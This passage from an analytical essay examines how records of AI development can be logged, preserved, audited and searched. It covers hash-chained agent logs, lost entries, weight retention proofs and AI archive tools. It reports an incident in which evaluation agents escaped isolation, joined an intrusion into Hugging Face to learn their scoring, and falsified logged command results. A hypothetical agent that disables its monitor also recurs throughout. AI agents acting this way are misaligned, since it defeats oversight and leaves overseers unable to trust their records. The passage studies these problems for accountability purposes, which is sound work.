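Nakrani acknowledges that the perfect score is less informative than it looks. On their own, 2,000 successes would show only that the checker probably misses fewer than 1 in 670 changes. The mathematics gives much stronger assurance, because a changed entry can match the hash after it only if someone has found a collision. The trials mostly confirm that the programmer implemented the chain correctly.

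Someone who controls the storage can evade a hash chain by altering an entry and recomputing every later hash, or by cutting off the end of the log. Random trials rarely hit the last entry, but Bindschaedler and colleagues targeted it deliberately when they tested Agent Flight Recorder against an intruder who takes over the agent's machine. They tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions, adding one layer of protection at a time. The hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine positions but missed them at the last entry, which has no later entry to reveal the change. Merkle trees detected those changes too, but neither layer could detect a split view, in which different readers see different versions of the log. The system detected all ten split views once it published the trees' roots on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers maintain.

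At the fees the paper assumes, publishing a root after every 100 events would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 events on a cheap network built on the Ethereum blockchain, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. If the agent acts once a second, an intruder could rewrite at most the last 100 seconds or so of the log. Publishing after every ten events would shorten this to ten seconds and cost $22.95 for the same number of events on the cheaper network, which the invented company could easily afford for its safety test.

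### Missing entries

Whether an action reaches the log depends on the disk, the operating system, the number of programs writing at once and whether the action passed through the recorder at all. No theorem guarantees that an action will be logged, so engineers have to measure completeness by comparing the number of actions with the number of entries.

*The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes RuntimeGuard-AI V2, software that checks each request to an AI system against a policy and then allows or refuses it. Such software can answer fastest by replying before it saves the record, but if the machine crashes in between, the action may go ahead without being recorded. RuntimeGuard-AI V2 therefore gives the caller a signed receipt showing whether the record had reached permanent storage before the reply. After a crash, the software discards only an unfinished final entry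 and rejects any log with a gap in its numbering. The design handles crashes, damaged files and repeated requests, but it does not protect against an administrator who replaces the software, keys and logs together.

Beshane measured how much the software slows down when it waits for storage. On one Apple computer, it handled 27,193 requests a second without waiting, with a typical delay of 0.14 milliseconds. When it waited, it handled about 242 a second, with a delay of 16 milliseconds. More processor threads did not help, because every record has to join a single queue to stay in order. A delay of 16 milliseconds is trivial for an agent that takes seconds per step, so a company testing a dangerous model has little reason not to wait. A service with thousands of users might prefer the faster setting, and its receipts would at least show which setting it used.

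Entries can also disappear when several programs write at the same time. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a design in which separate components propose, approve, carry out and audit an agent's actions. Jing assumed that the agent might be hostile but could not touch the approval software or the ledger. The ledger was complete when actions came one at a time, but it silently lost 9.66 percent of its entries with two programs writing at once, 21.93 percent with four, and 31.32 percent with eight. Jing then made each program lock the file and force its entry onto the disk before the next could write. After this change, no entries were lost in any repetition, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The software that read the ledger also skipped damaged lines without a warning, so someone had to count them separately.

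A hash chain computed over the surviving entries would have passed every check. Suppose the safety team in the invented case ran its test on eight machines that shared a ledger like this one, and the agent switched off its monitor in 14 runs, leaving one entry each time. If 31 percent of the entries were lost at random, about ten of the 14 would remain. The researcher's memo would then appear exaggerated, even though nobody had falsified anything.

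### An operator who wants the log to fail

All four systems depend on an operator who wants the log to be complete. Nakrani assumes honest recording, Beshane trusts the installed software, and Jing keeps the ledger out of reach of the agent but not of the agent's owner. Agent Flight Recorder limits what the owner can rewrite, but Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that an operator may deliberately delay publishing the log's roots.

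A company that wanted to lose an entry would not need to break any cryptography. It could skip waiting for entries to reach storage, then restart the machine before the entry was saved. It could also leave out the file lock and blame the gaps on heavy use. Either would look like an ordinary fault. A system is safer if it stops when it cannot keep a record, but this safeguard can fail. Jing deliberately broke the system in 32 ways, for example by making the ledger unwritable, and it stopped in 87.5 percent of cases. Someone who knew which faults did not stop it could cause them on purpose.

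A realistic test would give a team full administrator rights and ask it to carry out certain actions without leaving a trace. Outsiders with their own list of those actions would then look for gaps in the logs. None of the four evaluations did this, so their results are weak evidence of what would happen if the people running the system were under investigation.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the recorder on hardware that signs a statement of which software is running. Outsiders could compare this statement with a published version of the software, so the operator could not quietly install a recorder that skips entries. They have not built this yet. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose that the user's system, the agent and any outside service each make their own record of the same event, with shared identifiers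 to link them. They want the records stored separately from the agent, because an agent's own records cannot by themselves stop someone from later denying what it did. Records from several parties would help when an agent books a flight or makes a payment, but much less with an internal safety test, where one company runs everything.

### Draft standards for agents' logs

Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Drafts expire after six months unless renewed, and are supposed to be cited only as "work in progress". Theirs, an individual proposal, expires on 11 March 2027.

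Sharif (2026) wrote in March, in the draft *Agent Audit Trail*, that no standard existed for logging agents' activities. He proposes a hash-chained format in which every entry must give the time, the agent's identity, the action and the outcome. To protect privacy, the format stores hashes of inputs and outputs rather than their content, so an investigator would also need the originals, which someone would have to have kept. Sharif renewed the draft in August, and it now expires on 19 February 2027.

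A third draft, *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026), which expires on 22 January 2027, overstates what its method can prove. Kamimura rightly notes that many logs can prove that nobody altered an entry but not that nobody left one out, and proposes to fix this with Merkle trees and numbered entries. These can show that an entry disappeared from the log, but not that someone never submitted it.

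More formal standards are closer to completion. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that an international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and a European counterpart had reached the enquiry stage, so neither was final at the time.

### What outsiders learned from OpenAI's logs

During a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages, and many of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face. The incident gave outsiders a rare chance to work with an AI company's internal records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report what they could establish. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety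 group.

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the main channel the agents had used for messages, and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the models had written as they worked. The first batch held only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI said it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out the limits of that selection, and on their third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for any agent that had used the channel.

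They then measured how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random and looking in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90 percent of the activity, since many transcripts had small gaps. The method works because the messages and the transcripts are two records of the same events. But OpenAI supplied both, so the comparison could not reveal anything missing from both.

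The investigators established from the logs that roughly 1,200 agents had used the channel and about 700 had joined the intrusion. About 95 percent of those involved were copies of one unreleased research model. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored, and they recognised that the intrusion was outside their task. The investigators inferred the motives from the agents' written reasoning. Agent Flight Recorder leaves such reasoning out, partly because it may be private or commercially sensitive, and Sharif's format stores at most a hash of it. With only such a log, investigators could have worked out what the agents did but would have had much less evidence of why.

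The transcripts gave start and end times but no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct an approximate sequence. In at least 96 transcripts, over 7 percent of the total, agents had deliberately falsified the recorded results of some commands. The falsifications found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. They also saw agents try to edit or delete messages. They never saw an attempt succeed, but could not rule out that some had. The three investigators had far too much material to read in six days, so they relied heavily on AI analysts, which made frequent errors and were copies of a model that had taken part in the incident.

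OpenAI also set the terms. It limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the similar message channels that agents had used since May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. It could redact anything that was not public, although the investigators say they point out every redaction that was important to their conclusions. Wijk and colleagues took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They admit that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing. They stand by their findings, and I see no reason to doubt them. But a company under suspicion could agree to the same terms and choose dates that leave out the most damaging events.

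### The model as a record

The investigators could not query the research model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. The investigators could read what it had done in July but could not test how it would have behaved with different instructions.

Outsiders routinely lose this chance when a company retires a model that ran only on its own computers. Companies have an ordinary reason to retire models. Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation* quotes Anthropic as saying that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. In *AI model history is being lost*, Vale found only one notable earlier discussion of the problem.

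Storing a model costs far less than running it for customers. On 4 November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to write a report on each retired model and to interview the model about its development and use. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first to go through the whole process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

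The commitment is valuable, but it doesn't cover everything an inquiry might want. A company may run its most alarming safety tests on an early version that it never releases and hardly uses. The commitment also ends if Anthropic ceases to exist, and it gives outsiders no right to examine the weights.

If the invented company had kept the exact version it tested, an investigator could repeat the disputed test. One repetition would prove little. When Jing gave three language models the same cases five times each, at the setting that should make answers vary least, all five answers agreed in only 48.7 to 71.3 percent of cases, depending on the model. Suppose the safety team did 100 runs, and the agent switched off its monitor in 14 of them according to the memo but in 4 according to the test report. Another 100 runs would usually produce between 7 and 21 cases if the true rate is 14 percent,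 and rarely more than 8 if it is 4 percent. The investigator could therefore probably tell which document was right, even if the original logs were gone.

### Proving that the weights still exist

Outsiders currently have no way to check whether a company has kept a model. An August 2026 proposal called "proof of retention" would have companies publish a fingerprint of each model's weights when they archive them, then regularly publish a short proof that they still hold the file. It uses a proof of retrievability, which lets someone check that a file is intact without receiving it.

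In a simple version, an auditor divides the file into blocks, treats each block as a number, and computes a tag for it from secret values. Suppose there are three blocks, 3, 5 and 8. The auditor secretly chooses the multiplier 2 and the extra numbers 7, 1 and 4. Each tag is the block times 2 plus its extra number, so the tags are 13, 11 and 20. The company stores the blocks and the tags, and the auditor needs to keep only the secret values. The check then goes as follows:

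1. The auditor asks for the first block plus three times the third, and for the same combination of their tags.
2. The company returns 3 + 3 × 8 = 27 for the blocks and 13 + 3 × 20 = 73 for the tags.
3. The auditor multiplies 27 by 2 and adds the matching extra numbers, 7 + 3 × 4 = 19. The result is 73, so the answer is correct.

A company that had deleted the third block could only guess the right pair of numbers. Real systems work with remainders, as in key splitting, which makes a lucky guess practically impossible. The auditor must choose a new, unpredictable combination each time, or the company could calculate the answers in advance and delete the file. Someone with enough answers could solve for the blocks, so secret weights need a version that also masks the answers. More elaborate versions let anyone do the check, and the proposal is for one of these.

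The auditor can check a random sample of the blocks instead of all of them. Before archiving the file, the company can add redundant data so that any 90 percent of the blocks are enough to rebuild the whole file. The company would then lose the model only if it lost more than a tenth of the blocks, and a check of 100 random blocks would miss a loss that large less than once in 37,000 attempts.

The proposal estimates that storing a model of several terabytes would cost a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with spare copies, which is well under 0.1 percent of the cost of training it. Cost is therefore a poor reason to delete a model. Unlike depositing the weights with someone else, proving that the company still has them creates no new copies that could be stolen. However, the proofs don't protect the weights if the company collapses and stops paying for storage.

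A proof of retrievability shows only that a company still has whatever file it registered, so a company could register a file full of zeros, keep it for decades and pass every check. The proposal therefore requires an independent auditor to certify the original file, using the kind of access that outside evaluators may already have for safety tests.

The auditor should check that the registered file matches the model customers are using while that model is still in use. It could load the file, ask it a large set of questions, and compare its answers with those of the model in use. Because answers vary from run to run, the comparison would be statistical and might not distinguish two closely related versions. The auditor would also need to confirm that the company had registered the version it tested for safety, which could differ from the version it released. That requires trustworthy logs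 of which version the company tested, in addition to the weights.

The auditor should also check what else the company has archived. If the company registers an encrypted file and later destroys the key, it will pass every check with a file that nobody can read. Anyone repeating the board's disputed test would also need the software that runs the model, the instructions the agent received, and the simulated computer system with the monitor the agent switched off, so the company would have to archive and register these along with the weights.

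## Tests of AI systems that write, search and summarise records

The investigators of the Hugging Face intrusion had to rely on error-prone AI analysts, and later readers of the AI transition's records will often have to do the same. AI may also have written the document they are reading, controlled whether they could see it, or selected it from millions of others. Researchers have measured errors at several of these steps, mostly with small, cheap or older models. The best systems of late 2026 would probably make fewer errors.

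### Notes and minutes

Ontario approved AI tools that transcribe doctors' consultations and write the medical notes. In May 2026 the province's auditor general reported that most of these tools had produced inaccurate, incomplete or fabricated notes, according to OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026). Official approval was therefore weak evidence that a tool worked. A doctor can correct a note while the consultation is still fresh, but someone who reads an AI summary of a board meeting five years later has no fresh memory to check it against.

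AutoMin, a research competition in automatic minute-taking, has tried using one AI to check another's minutes. In the 2023 competition, GPT-4 scored minutes separately for adequacy, fluency, grammar and relevance. According to *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025), the four scores were closely correlated with one another (above 0.8) but agreed poorly with the scores people gave to whole documents. A checker like that could give well-written minutes a high mark for adequacy even if they left out a researcher's objection. GPT-4 is now an old model, but a company that uses a newer one to check minutes should first show that its scores match people's.

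A tool can also summarise the same meeting differently each time. Columbia Journalism Review's *I tested how well AI tools work for journalism* allowed for this by running four chatbots five times each on records of local government meetings. An investigator with the board's transcript could use the same model and instructions to produce 100 new summaries. If 95 of them mentioned the objection, its absence from the summary on file would be suspicious. If only half did, the omission could easily be due to chance.

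### Predicting what will matter

Archives also want AI to describe and sort records, a job they used to do with crude labels. By 2006 the US State Department had accumulated 27 million electronic records, including diplomatic cables, each with subject tags that its author had chosen. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets* (Souza, Coelho and colleagues, 2016) describes how archivists kept everything under 93 tags, such as military affairs, and sampled about 7,000 cables to decide which of the other 95 tags to keep. Most of the cables they discarded were about visas, staff and finance.

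AI could read every cable instead of relying on tags. But a model trained on archivists' past choices learns what they thought was important, and people are poor judges of importance. Risi and Sharma used historians' archives and machine learning and found that many events later seen as historic attracted little attention at the time. The OpenAI engineers' messages from May 2026 would have looked just as unimportant. Predicted importance is a reasonable guide to which records an archive should describe first, because the archive can correct a mistake later, but it is a bad reason to destroy any record.

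### Declassifying diplomatic cables

In the United States, classified records of lasting historical value are declassified after 25 years unless a reviewer finds grounds to keep them secret. The State Department began testing AI for this review in 2022. It trained a model on reviewers' past decisions to score each new cable from 0 (release) to 1 (withhold), and people read the cables with scores in the middle. Government Executive (2023) reported that in a pilot on more than 78,000 cables from 1997, the model's decisions matched those of human reviewers about 96 percent of the time.

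That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because reviewers release nearly everything. They eventually cleared 98 percent of the cables from 1998, so a program that released every cable would have scored 98 percent and exposed every remaining secret. Stehle, Gersch and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Declassification and FOIA Requests*, give more useful figures from the 1998 review, with separate results for each kind of decision:

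| Human check | AI's decision | Cables checked | Reviewers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Release | 1,587 | 99.9% |
| First | Withhold | 1,427 | 86.9% |
| Second, after retraining | Release | 2,037 | 99.5% |
| Second, after retraining | Withhold | 405 | 58.1% |

In the second check, reviewers rejected about four in ten of the AI's decisions to withhold. The department found that the reviewers had misread its guidance, and agreement recovered once it reminded them of the policy. Because reviewers can be wrong, their agreement or disagreement with the model doesn't prove whether the model was right.

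The department sensibly had people check every cable that the AI marked as one to withhold or as uncertain, but only a random sample of those it marked for release. No cable stayed secret on the AI's classification alone, and the AI could still decide 80 percent of the cases. At the error rate in the second check, a reviewer would have withheld about 500 of every 100,000 cables released unread.

By June 2024 the AI had reviewed 450,000 cables, according to the US Department of State's *AI Pilot Results* (2024). Timothy Kootz, a senior official responsible for the work, said at a 2026 panel sponsored by a software vendor that the tools were faster and more consistent than a human team (Federal News Network, 2026). Consistency also has a drawback, because a model that misjudges one cable will probably misjudge every similar one, whereas different human reviewers make different mistakes.

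Columbia University's History Lab, led by the historian Matthew Connelly, has studied the same problem for more than a decade. In 2016 it used nearly a million cables from the 1970s to train software that identified 90 percent of the classified ones, with fewer than 11 percent false positives. Hundreds of the apparent false positives were in fact secret cables that officials had mislabelled as unclassified. Inconsistent classification decisions limit how accurate a model trained on them can be.

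More recently, Columbia University History Lab's *History Lab AI* reported 93 percent accuracy at predicting classification. Neither this figure nor the 96 percent measures how many secrets the software misses. In *Declaration of Matthew Connelly*, filed in a lawsuit over the Presidential Records Act, Connelly (2026) told the federal court in Washington that the group is now developing language models for the task, using digitised records from Jimmy Carter's presidential library.

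### Flagging advice and opinions

Freedom of information officers have a harder task than spotting military secrets. US law lets an agency withhold the advice and opinions that officials exchange before a decision, but the agency must generally release the facts around them, so someone has to go through each document sentence by sentence.

Jason Baron, a professor at the University of Maryland, helped to build the FOIA Assistant, which suggests passages to withhold and lets an officer accept or reject each one. *Decision support for detecting sensitive text in government records* (Branting, Brown and colleagues, 2023; in the journal's 2025 volume), which Baron co-wrote, describes the tool. The researchers trained it on sentences they had labelled from Clinton White House files. For example, they labelled a suggestion that the president could announce a new child-care corps as deliberative,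 but not a survey finding about prisoners' benefits.

*To Redact, or not to Redact?* (Larooij and Graus, 2026) tested newer language models on 4,502 of these sentences, 1,291 of them deliberative. One of the models was small enough to run on an agency's own computer, which matters because agencies often cannot send unreviewed files to an outside company.

| System | Deliberative sentences it found | Flagged sentences that were deliberative |
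|---|---|---|
| BERT, the model in the earlier work | 71% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, a small local model, with its best instructions | 80% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, with a simple question | 81% | 55% |

At these rates, the local model would miss about 260 deliberative sentences and wrongly flag about 870 others. An officer who accepted every suggestion would withhold 27 percent of the sentences the public was entitled to read.

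Tools like the local model are best at detecting the kind of language people tend to use when they object. Among the sentences that every version of Larooij and Graus's method classified correctly, first-person words appeared in 85 percent of the deliberative ones and 35 percent of the rest, and verbs such as "could" and "should" appeared in 75 percent and 17 percent. If an official in the invented case wrote "I don't think we should accept this test", the software would be very likely to flag it. Flagging it would be legally correct, but an investigator would lose the best evidence that someone in the agency had disagreed.

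These results come from the files of two White House officials, and the labels do not reflect the surrounding document, which a real officer would read. There is also little to compare them with. In 2016 Souza and colleagues complained that the government had never run a controlled experiment on how often its reviewers agree. Still, Branting and colleagues cite a study in which even a moderately accurate classifier made human reviewers faster and more accurate. This is a good argument for using such tools to assist people.

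### Removing the sensitive parts

Once someone has decided what is sensitive, removing it is harder than deleting names. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) uses 514 texts, mostly emails from the energy company Enron and from Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state. It lists 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from the texts and marks which ones various secrecy policies would protect. Eleven models redacted the texts, and another model then judged which facts a reader could still infer.

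Deleting sensitive words removed only 36 to 52 percent of the protected facts, because the others could be inferred from the remaining text. Rewriting the text worked better. GPT-5-mini removed the most protected facts, 80.9 percent after two rounds of rewriting, but kept only 37.6 percent of the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4 removed 68.5 percent of the protected facts and kept 55.8 percent of the harmless ones. The texts were unusually full of sensitive material, so an ordinary archive might lose fewer harmless facts.

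Rewriting is a poor way to redact records in any case, because it can add sentences the author never wrote without marking the changes. Black bars show where text is missing and leave the rest in the author's words.

### What a search misses

Suppose 10,000 pages in the invented company's files are relevant to the release. If the investigator's search tool finds 90 percent of them, it misses 1,000 pages.

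If the tool misses pages at random, the harm is limited, because important documents usually exist in several places, such as the safety team's folder, the directors' papers and a few mailboxes. If there were five copies of the memo, the chance of missing them all would be 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. But suppose the executives' chats survive only as 1,000 screenshots, and the tool can't read text in images. It finds every other relevant page, so it still scores 90 percent. The investigator reads the 9,000 pages it found and concludes that the executives never discussed the memo in private.

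Search tools probably have similar blind spots. History Lab's archive assistant turns passages and questions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then retrieves the passages closest to the question. Its results depend heavily on how well software has read the scanned pages. Its makers advise users to imitate the formal tone of government documents, for example by asking for a "CIA assessment of Soviet threat" rather than the CIA's "feelings about Soviet union". A chat thread full of jokes and abbreviations may therefore be harder to find than formal minutes.

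The State Department's database of cables from the 1970s has lost the text of about 128,000 cables, though it still holds their sender, date and subject. Souza and colleagues found that the text was missing for 22 percent of secret cables, compared with 6.5 percent of the less sensitive ones. Almost nothing survives in the database from the first half of December 1975, when President Gerald Ford and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, met President Suharto of Indonesia and in effect approved his plan to conquer East Timor. A printed copy of the cable about that meeting survived.

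The National Archives says the department lost some cables while moving data between systems and deleted others on purpose. Nobody has shown that Kissinger's staff deleted these cables to protect him. But a historian who searched the database would find the fewest cables on some of his most controversial decisions, even though many of the missing texts still exist on microfilm.

### Answers from archives and news

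An archive assistant retrieves passages, as a search tool does, and then uses a language model to write an answer from them. In the largest relevant test, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. ASIS International's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* reports that they found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. Those assistants could draw on the whole web. An assistant restricted to an archive's own documents might do better, but its users are less likely to notice a mistake than journalists reading about their own stories.

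Restricting an assistant to vetted documents can exclude most of an archive from its answers. According to *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of instant history*, the European Parliament's assistant draws on only 75,000 files that staff have checked for quality, out of 1.5 million, and bases each answer on at most ten of them. The other 95% of the files can't appear in any answer. The article adds that two people may get different answers to the same question, and that a model's safety filters may suppress some sources.

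History Lab reports that its pilot had about 300 users and 800 conversations, but its figures don't measure how often the assistant was wrong.

### Burying a record without altering it

A custodian could exploit these weaknesses to hide a record. The following argument is about what the tools make possible, not a known case.

Suppose the invented company gives an inquiry ten million files and an assistant to search them. The memo is among the files, and its hash matches the one the company published before the vote. The company could still make it very hard to find:

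- It could leave the memo's folder out of the search index because staff had not yet checked its quality.
- It could supply the memo as a poor scan, if the published hash was of that scan.
- It could rank final reports above drafts and internal correspondence.
- It could add ten bland documents about the same test, which would fill all ten places in the answer.
- It could instruct the assistant to avoid unverified allegations about staff.

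Each of these has a plausible innocent explanation, and the company could reverse most of them before an audit. Hashes and transparency logs protect the files but not the software that searches them, so they would not reveal any of these.

The inquiry could ask for a list of every indexed file and compare it with the company's transparency log. It could also test the assistant on documents the inquiry already knows about. For example, if the researcher kept a copy of the memo, the inquiry could ask the assistant about the objection in several ways and see whether the memo came up. The safest course would be for the inquiry to copy all the files and search them with its own software.

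### Instant history and unread archives

*AI assistants in the archive and the lure of instant history*, by a historian and a philosopher, objects to how the assistants reach their answers as well as to the errors. Historians choose their sources, ask who made them and why, look for gaps, and compare their conclusions with other people's. An assistant goes straight from a few documents to a finished answer, and the user sees none of the choices in between. Officials, archivists, the staff who chose what to digitise and the assistant itself have all filtered what the user reads. Yet the European Parliament promised that its archives "now speak directly to citizens", and one enthusiast online welcomed history that was finally "not filtered".

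The article considers the reply that people misunderstood archives long before AI, but argues that they now rely on systems more opaque and error-prone than the experts those systems replace. Better models may weaken the point about errors but won't affect the main objection, because users of an assistant that never made a mistake still wouldn't see the documents it had passed over.

The volume of records, however, makes them slow to release. Baron and Wilczek (2026) report in *FOIA's Future* that the public can read less than 1 percent of the 634 million White House emails in the National Archives, largely because archivists check them by hand for personal information. Emails from George W. Bush's presidency that contain such information will stay closed by default until as late as 2084. The backlog of federal information requests grew from about 72,000 in 2012 to 222,000 in 2024.

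The State Department's declassification reviewers can process at most eight million pages a year, according to the American Historical Association. Barack Obama's presidential library holds 250 terabytes of records. The association counts a terabyte as about 6.5 million pages, so the library holds about 1.6 billion pages, which would take the reviewers 200 years. Even if the department needed to see only a tenth of them, the work would take 20 years. Without AI review, even if it is imperfect, nobody will read most of these records. Connelly adds that closed records are easier to destroy.

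The volume of records is a convincing reason to use AI for review and search, but a much weaker one for having it write answers. Nobody can read 1.6 billion pages, but a historian who has found the right 50 can read those without help. The article critical of archive assistants also values them for finding documents that share a theme but no keywords. An archive could satisfy both sides by first showing the list of documents and the number of matches it left out, and offering a summary only afterwards. The article suggests calling that summary a "document synthesis" so that nobody mistakes it for history.

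### Forged documents

A search can also turn up a document that was forged later. The possibility of forgery makes it easier to dismiss a genuine record as fake, an advantage that legal scholars call the liar's dividend.

Software that detects AI-written text is only a partial remedy. OpenAI withdrew its detector in 2023. It had identified just 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. Later detectors have done much better on unedited text, but they can still misclassify paraphrased text.

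When forgeries are rare, even a good detector can flag mostly genuine records. Suppose 10 of 10,000 emails are forged, and a detector catches 90 percent of forgeries but wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine emails. It will flag 9 forgeries and about 100 genuine emails, so only about one flagged email in twelve is forged. A more basic problem is that AI now writes many genuine records. An AI summary of a board meeting is authentic if the company's software produced it on the stated day. Correctly detecting that the summary is machine-written doesn't show when it was made or by whom.

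Signing records as they are created gives better evidence. The company's software could add a digital signature whenever the secretary saves the minutes, much as some cameras now sign photographs. The signature would prove that someone with access to the company's key had signed exactly that text. Adding an outside time-stamp would prevent the company from back-dating the minutes.

A signing device can be made to sign a fake. In 2025 Nikon suspended its photo-signing service after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image the camera had not taken. Signatures could also give companies too much control over what counts as genuine. A whistleblower's screenshot will usually be unsigned, and if courts became suspicious of everything unsigned, a company could discredit a genuine document by not signing it. Investigators will still need older methods, such as comparing a disputed memo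 with ordinary ones from the same office.

### Checks on the tools

The State Department's declassification figures are a good example of paradata. The department disclosed which years' decisions it had trained the model on, the scores at which the model acted alone, and how many cables people had checked. Outsiders can therefore tell that the model's decisions to withhold were less reliable than its decisions to release. For a search tool, paradata would include the version of the index, the files it left out, the exact question, the number of matches and the cut-off. Cameron and colleagues want paradata to cover the people who ran the process as well as the tools, and they cite a warning that somebody must be responsible for its accuracy. Paradata can explain how a tool reached a result, but someone still has to check whether the result is right.

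Links from an AI summary to the original records make false statements easy to catch. Open Council Network, which publishes AI summaries of council meetings, warns that its software may omit details, merge topics or make unsupported statements. It links to the agenda papers and recordings and asks readers to check the summaries against them. But links help much less with omissions, because a reader has to go through the whole recording to find what the summary left out.

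Comparing the results of two search tools can help estimate how many relevant pages both missed. Suppose one finds 9,000 relevant pages, the other finds 8,000, and 7,200 of these pages are found by both. The second tool has found 80 percent of the first tool's pages. If the tools make unrelated mistakes, it has probably found about 80 percent of all relevant pages, so the total is about 8,000 ÷ 0.8 = 10,000. Together the tools have found 9,800, which leaves about 200 that both missed.

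The method fails if both tools miss the same pages. If neither can read the 1,000 screenshots, the first may find all 9,000 other pages and the second 8,000 of them. The estimated total is then 9,000, and the investigator wrongly concludes that nothing is missing. The tools should therefore come from different makers and work in different ways, and neither should see the other's results. Larooij and Graus had a second copy of the local model review the first copy's answer and a third settle disagreements, and the share of deliberative sentences found fell from 46 to 40 percent.

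People can look for blind spots by sampling what the tools left out, but a simple random sample is inefficient. If the 1,000 missed pages are scattered among ten million rejected ones, an investigator would have to read about 30,000 pages to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one. Sampling each type of file separately works much better. If the company's files contain 20,000 screenshots and 1,000 of them are relevant, reading 60 at random gives the same 95 percent chance, and a single relevant one would show that the tool can't be trusted with screenshots.

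## Who should hold the records, and when they should open

An investigator can sample a collection for hidden files only if its custodian allows access to all of it. The invented company could keep its eight documents to itself, send copies to a national archive or an independent trustee, or spread them across several countries. Its choice determines who could destroy the researcher's memo or withhold it.

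### Five arrangements

| Custodian | Who could destroy the record | Who could keep it closed | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Executives, administrators, a later owner | The company, until a court orders otherwise | The company |
| A national archive | The government in power | The government, through secrecy rules or budget cuts | Officials; the company, before it sends the copy |
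| An independent trustee | The trustee; a court in its country | The trustee, or a court | The trustee; the company, before deposit |
| Several bodies in different countries | Only all of them together | Enough key-holders to block opening | Nobody alone, because the other copies would differ |
| Outside collectors | The collector, or a copyright holder who sues it | The publisher, by blocking the collector | The collector |

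If the company published a hash of its records before any dispute, the hash would expose later alterations no matter who held the records. It would not stop anyone from destroying the records or keeping them secret, so the choice of custodian matters mainly because of those two risks.

Organisations that keep their own files can ignore the people who are supposed to supervise them. *In Search of the Chill* (Badgley, Dixon and Dozois) describes how Canada's health department shredded case files on heroin, cocaine and LSD in 1980, although the National Archives had allowed it to destroy only the cannabis files. The department said it would continue shredding because its minister had publicly promised to destroy the files. In Britain, the Cabinet Office built up a store of unregistered papers over several decades, and outsiders could hardly have asked for papers that were not on any register.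 According to Librarianship.ca, papers from 1936 to 1951 began to reach Britain's National Archives only in May 2013.

A national archive can protect records better by receiving copies soon after a decision than by ruling on what others may destroy. But it is part of the state, and in the invented case the state accepted the company's notice. Officials might find the memo as embarrassing as the directors would. Governments can also change who runs the archive. President Trump dismissed the Archivist of the United States in February 2025, and Marco Rubio became acting Archivist as a result.

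An independent trustee, such as a university library, could hold a sealed copy under rules that the company could not change. However, the trustee could keep the copy sealed only as far as the law allowed. Researchers working for Boston College recorded interviews with former paramilitaries from Northern Ireland, many of whom believed the tapes would stay sealed until they died. In 2011 the US government subpoenaed some of the tapes for British police investigating a murder, and the courts eventually made the college hand over part of the collection. The college later offered to return recordings to the people interviewed, so historians may lose some of the archive.

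Copies in several countries protect the records against any one government, as the Texas copy of the Guatemalan police files did, but they also create more places from which a memo could leak.

### Why independence matters more than number

Suppose four bodies each hold a copy of the memo, and each has a 5 percent chance of losing it over the next thirty years. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all four copies is:

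0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00000625

That is about 6 in a million. Now suppose there is also a 1 percent chance of a single event that destroys all four, such as a court order that binds every custodian. The chance of losing everything becomes:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00000625 ≈ 0.01

The chance of losing every copy is now about 1 percent, or 1,600 times higher. Making forty copies instead of four would not reduce it, because the same event would destroy all forty. Two copies with no shared weakness would be safer, with a 0.25 percent chance of losing both. Keeping the original four and adding a fifth that the event could not reach would be safer still. If the fifth also had a 5 percent chance of loss, the risk of losing all five would be about 1 in 2,000.

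The percentages are made up, and nobody could estimate the chance of a hostile court order to within a percentage point. The comparison still holds as long as the shared risk is much larger than the risk of four separate accidents. Shared risks are easy to overlook. Three libraries may rent space from the same cloud provider, depend on one donor, or hold files that a single lost key would make unreadable. Archives connected to a network also share a risk, because AI agents that can break into one company's servers may be able to break into several archives. At least one copy should therefore be kept offline.

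An auditor checking whether a record is safe should ask, for each pair of copies, what single order, accident or bankruptcy could destroy both.

### Web archives and rescued data

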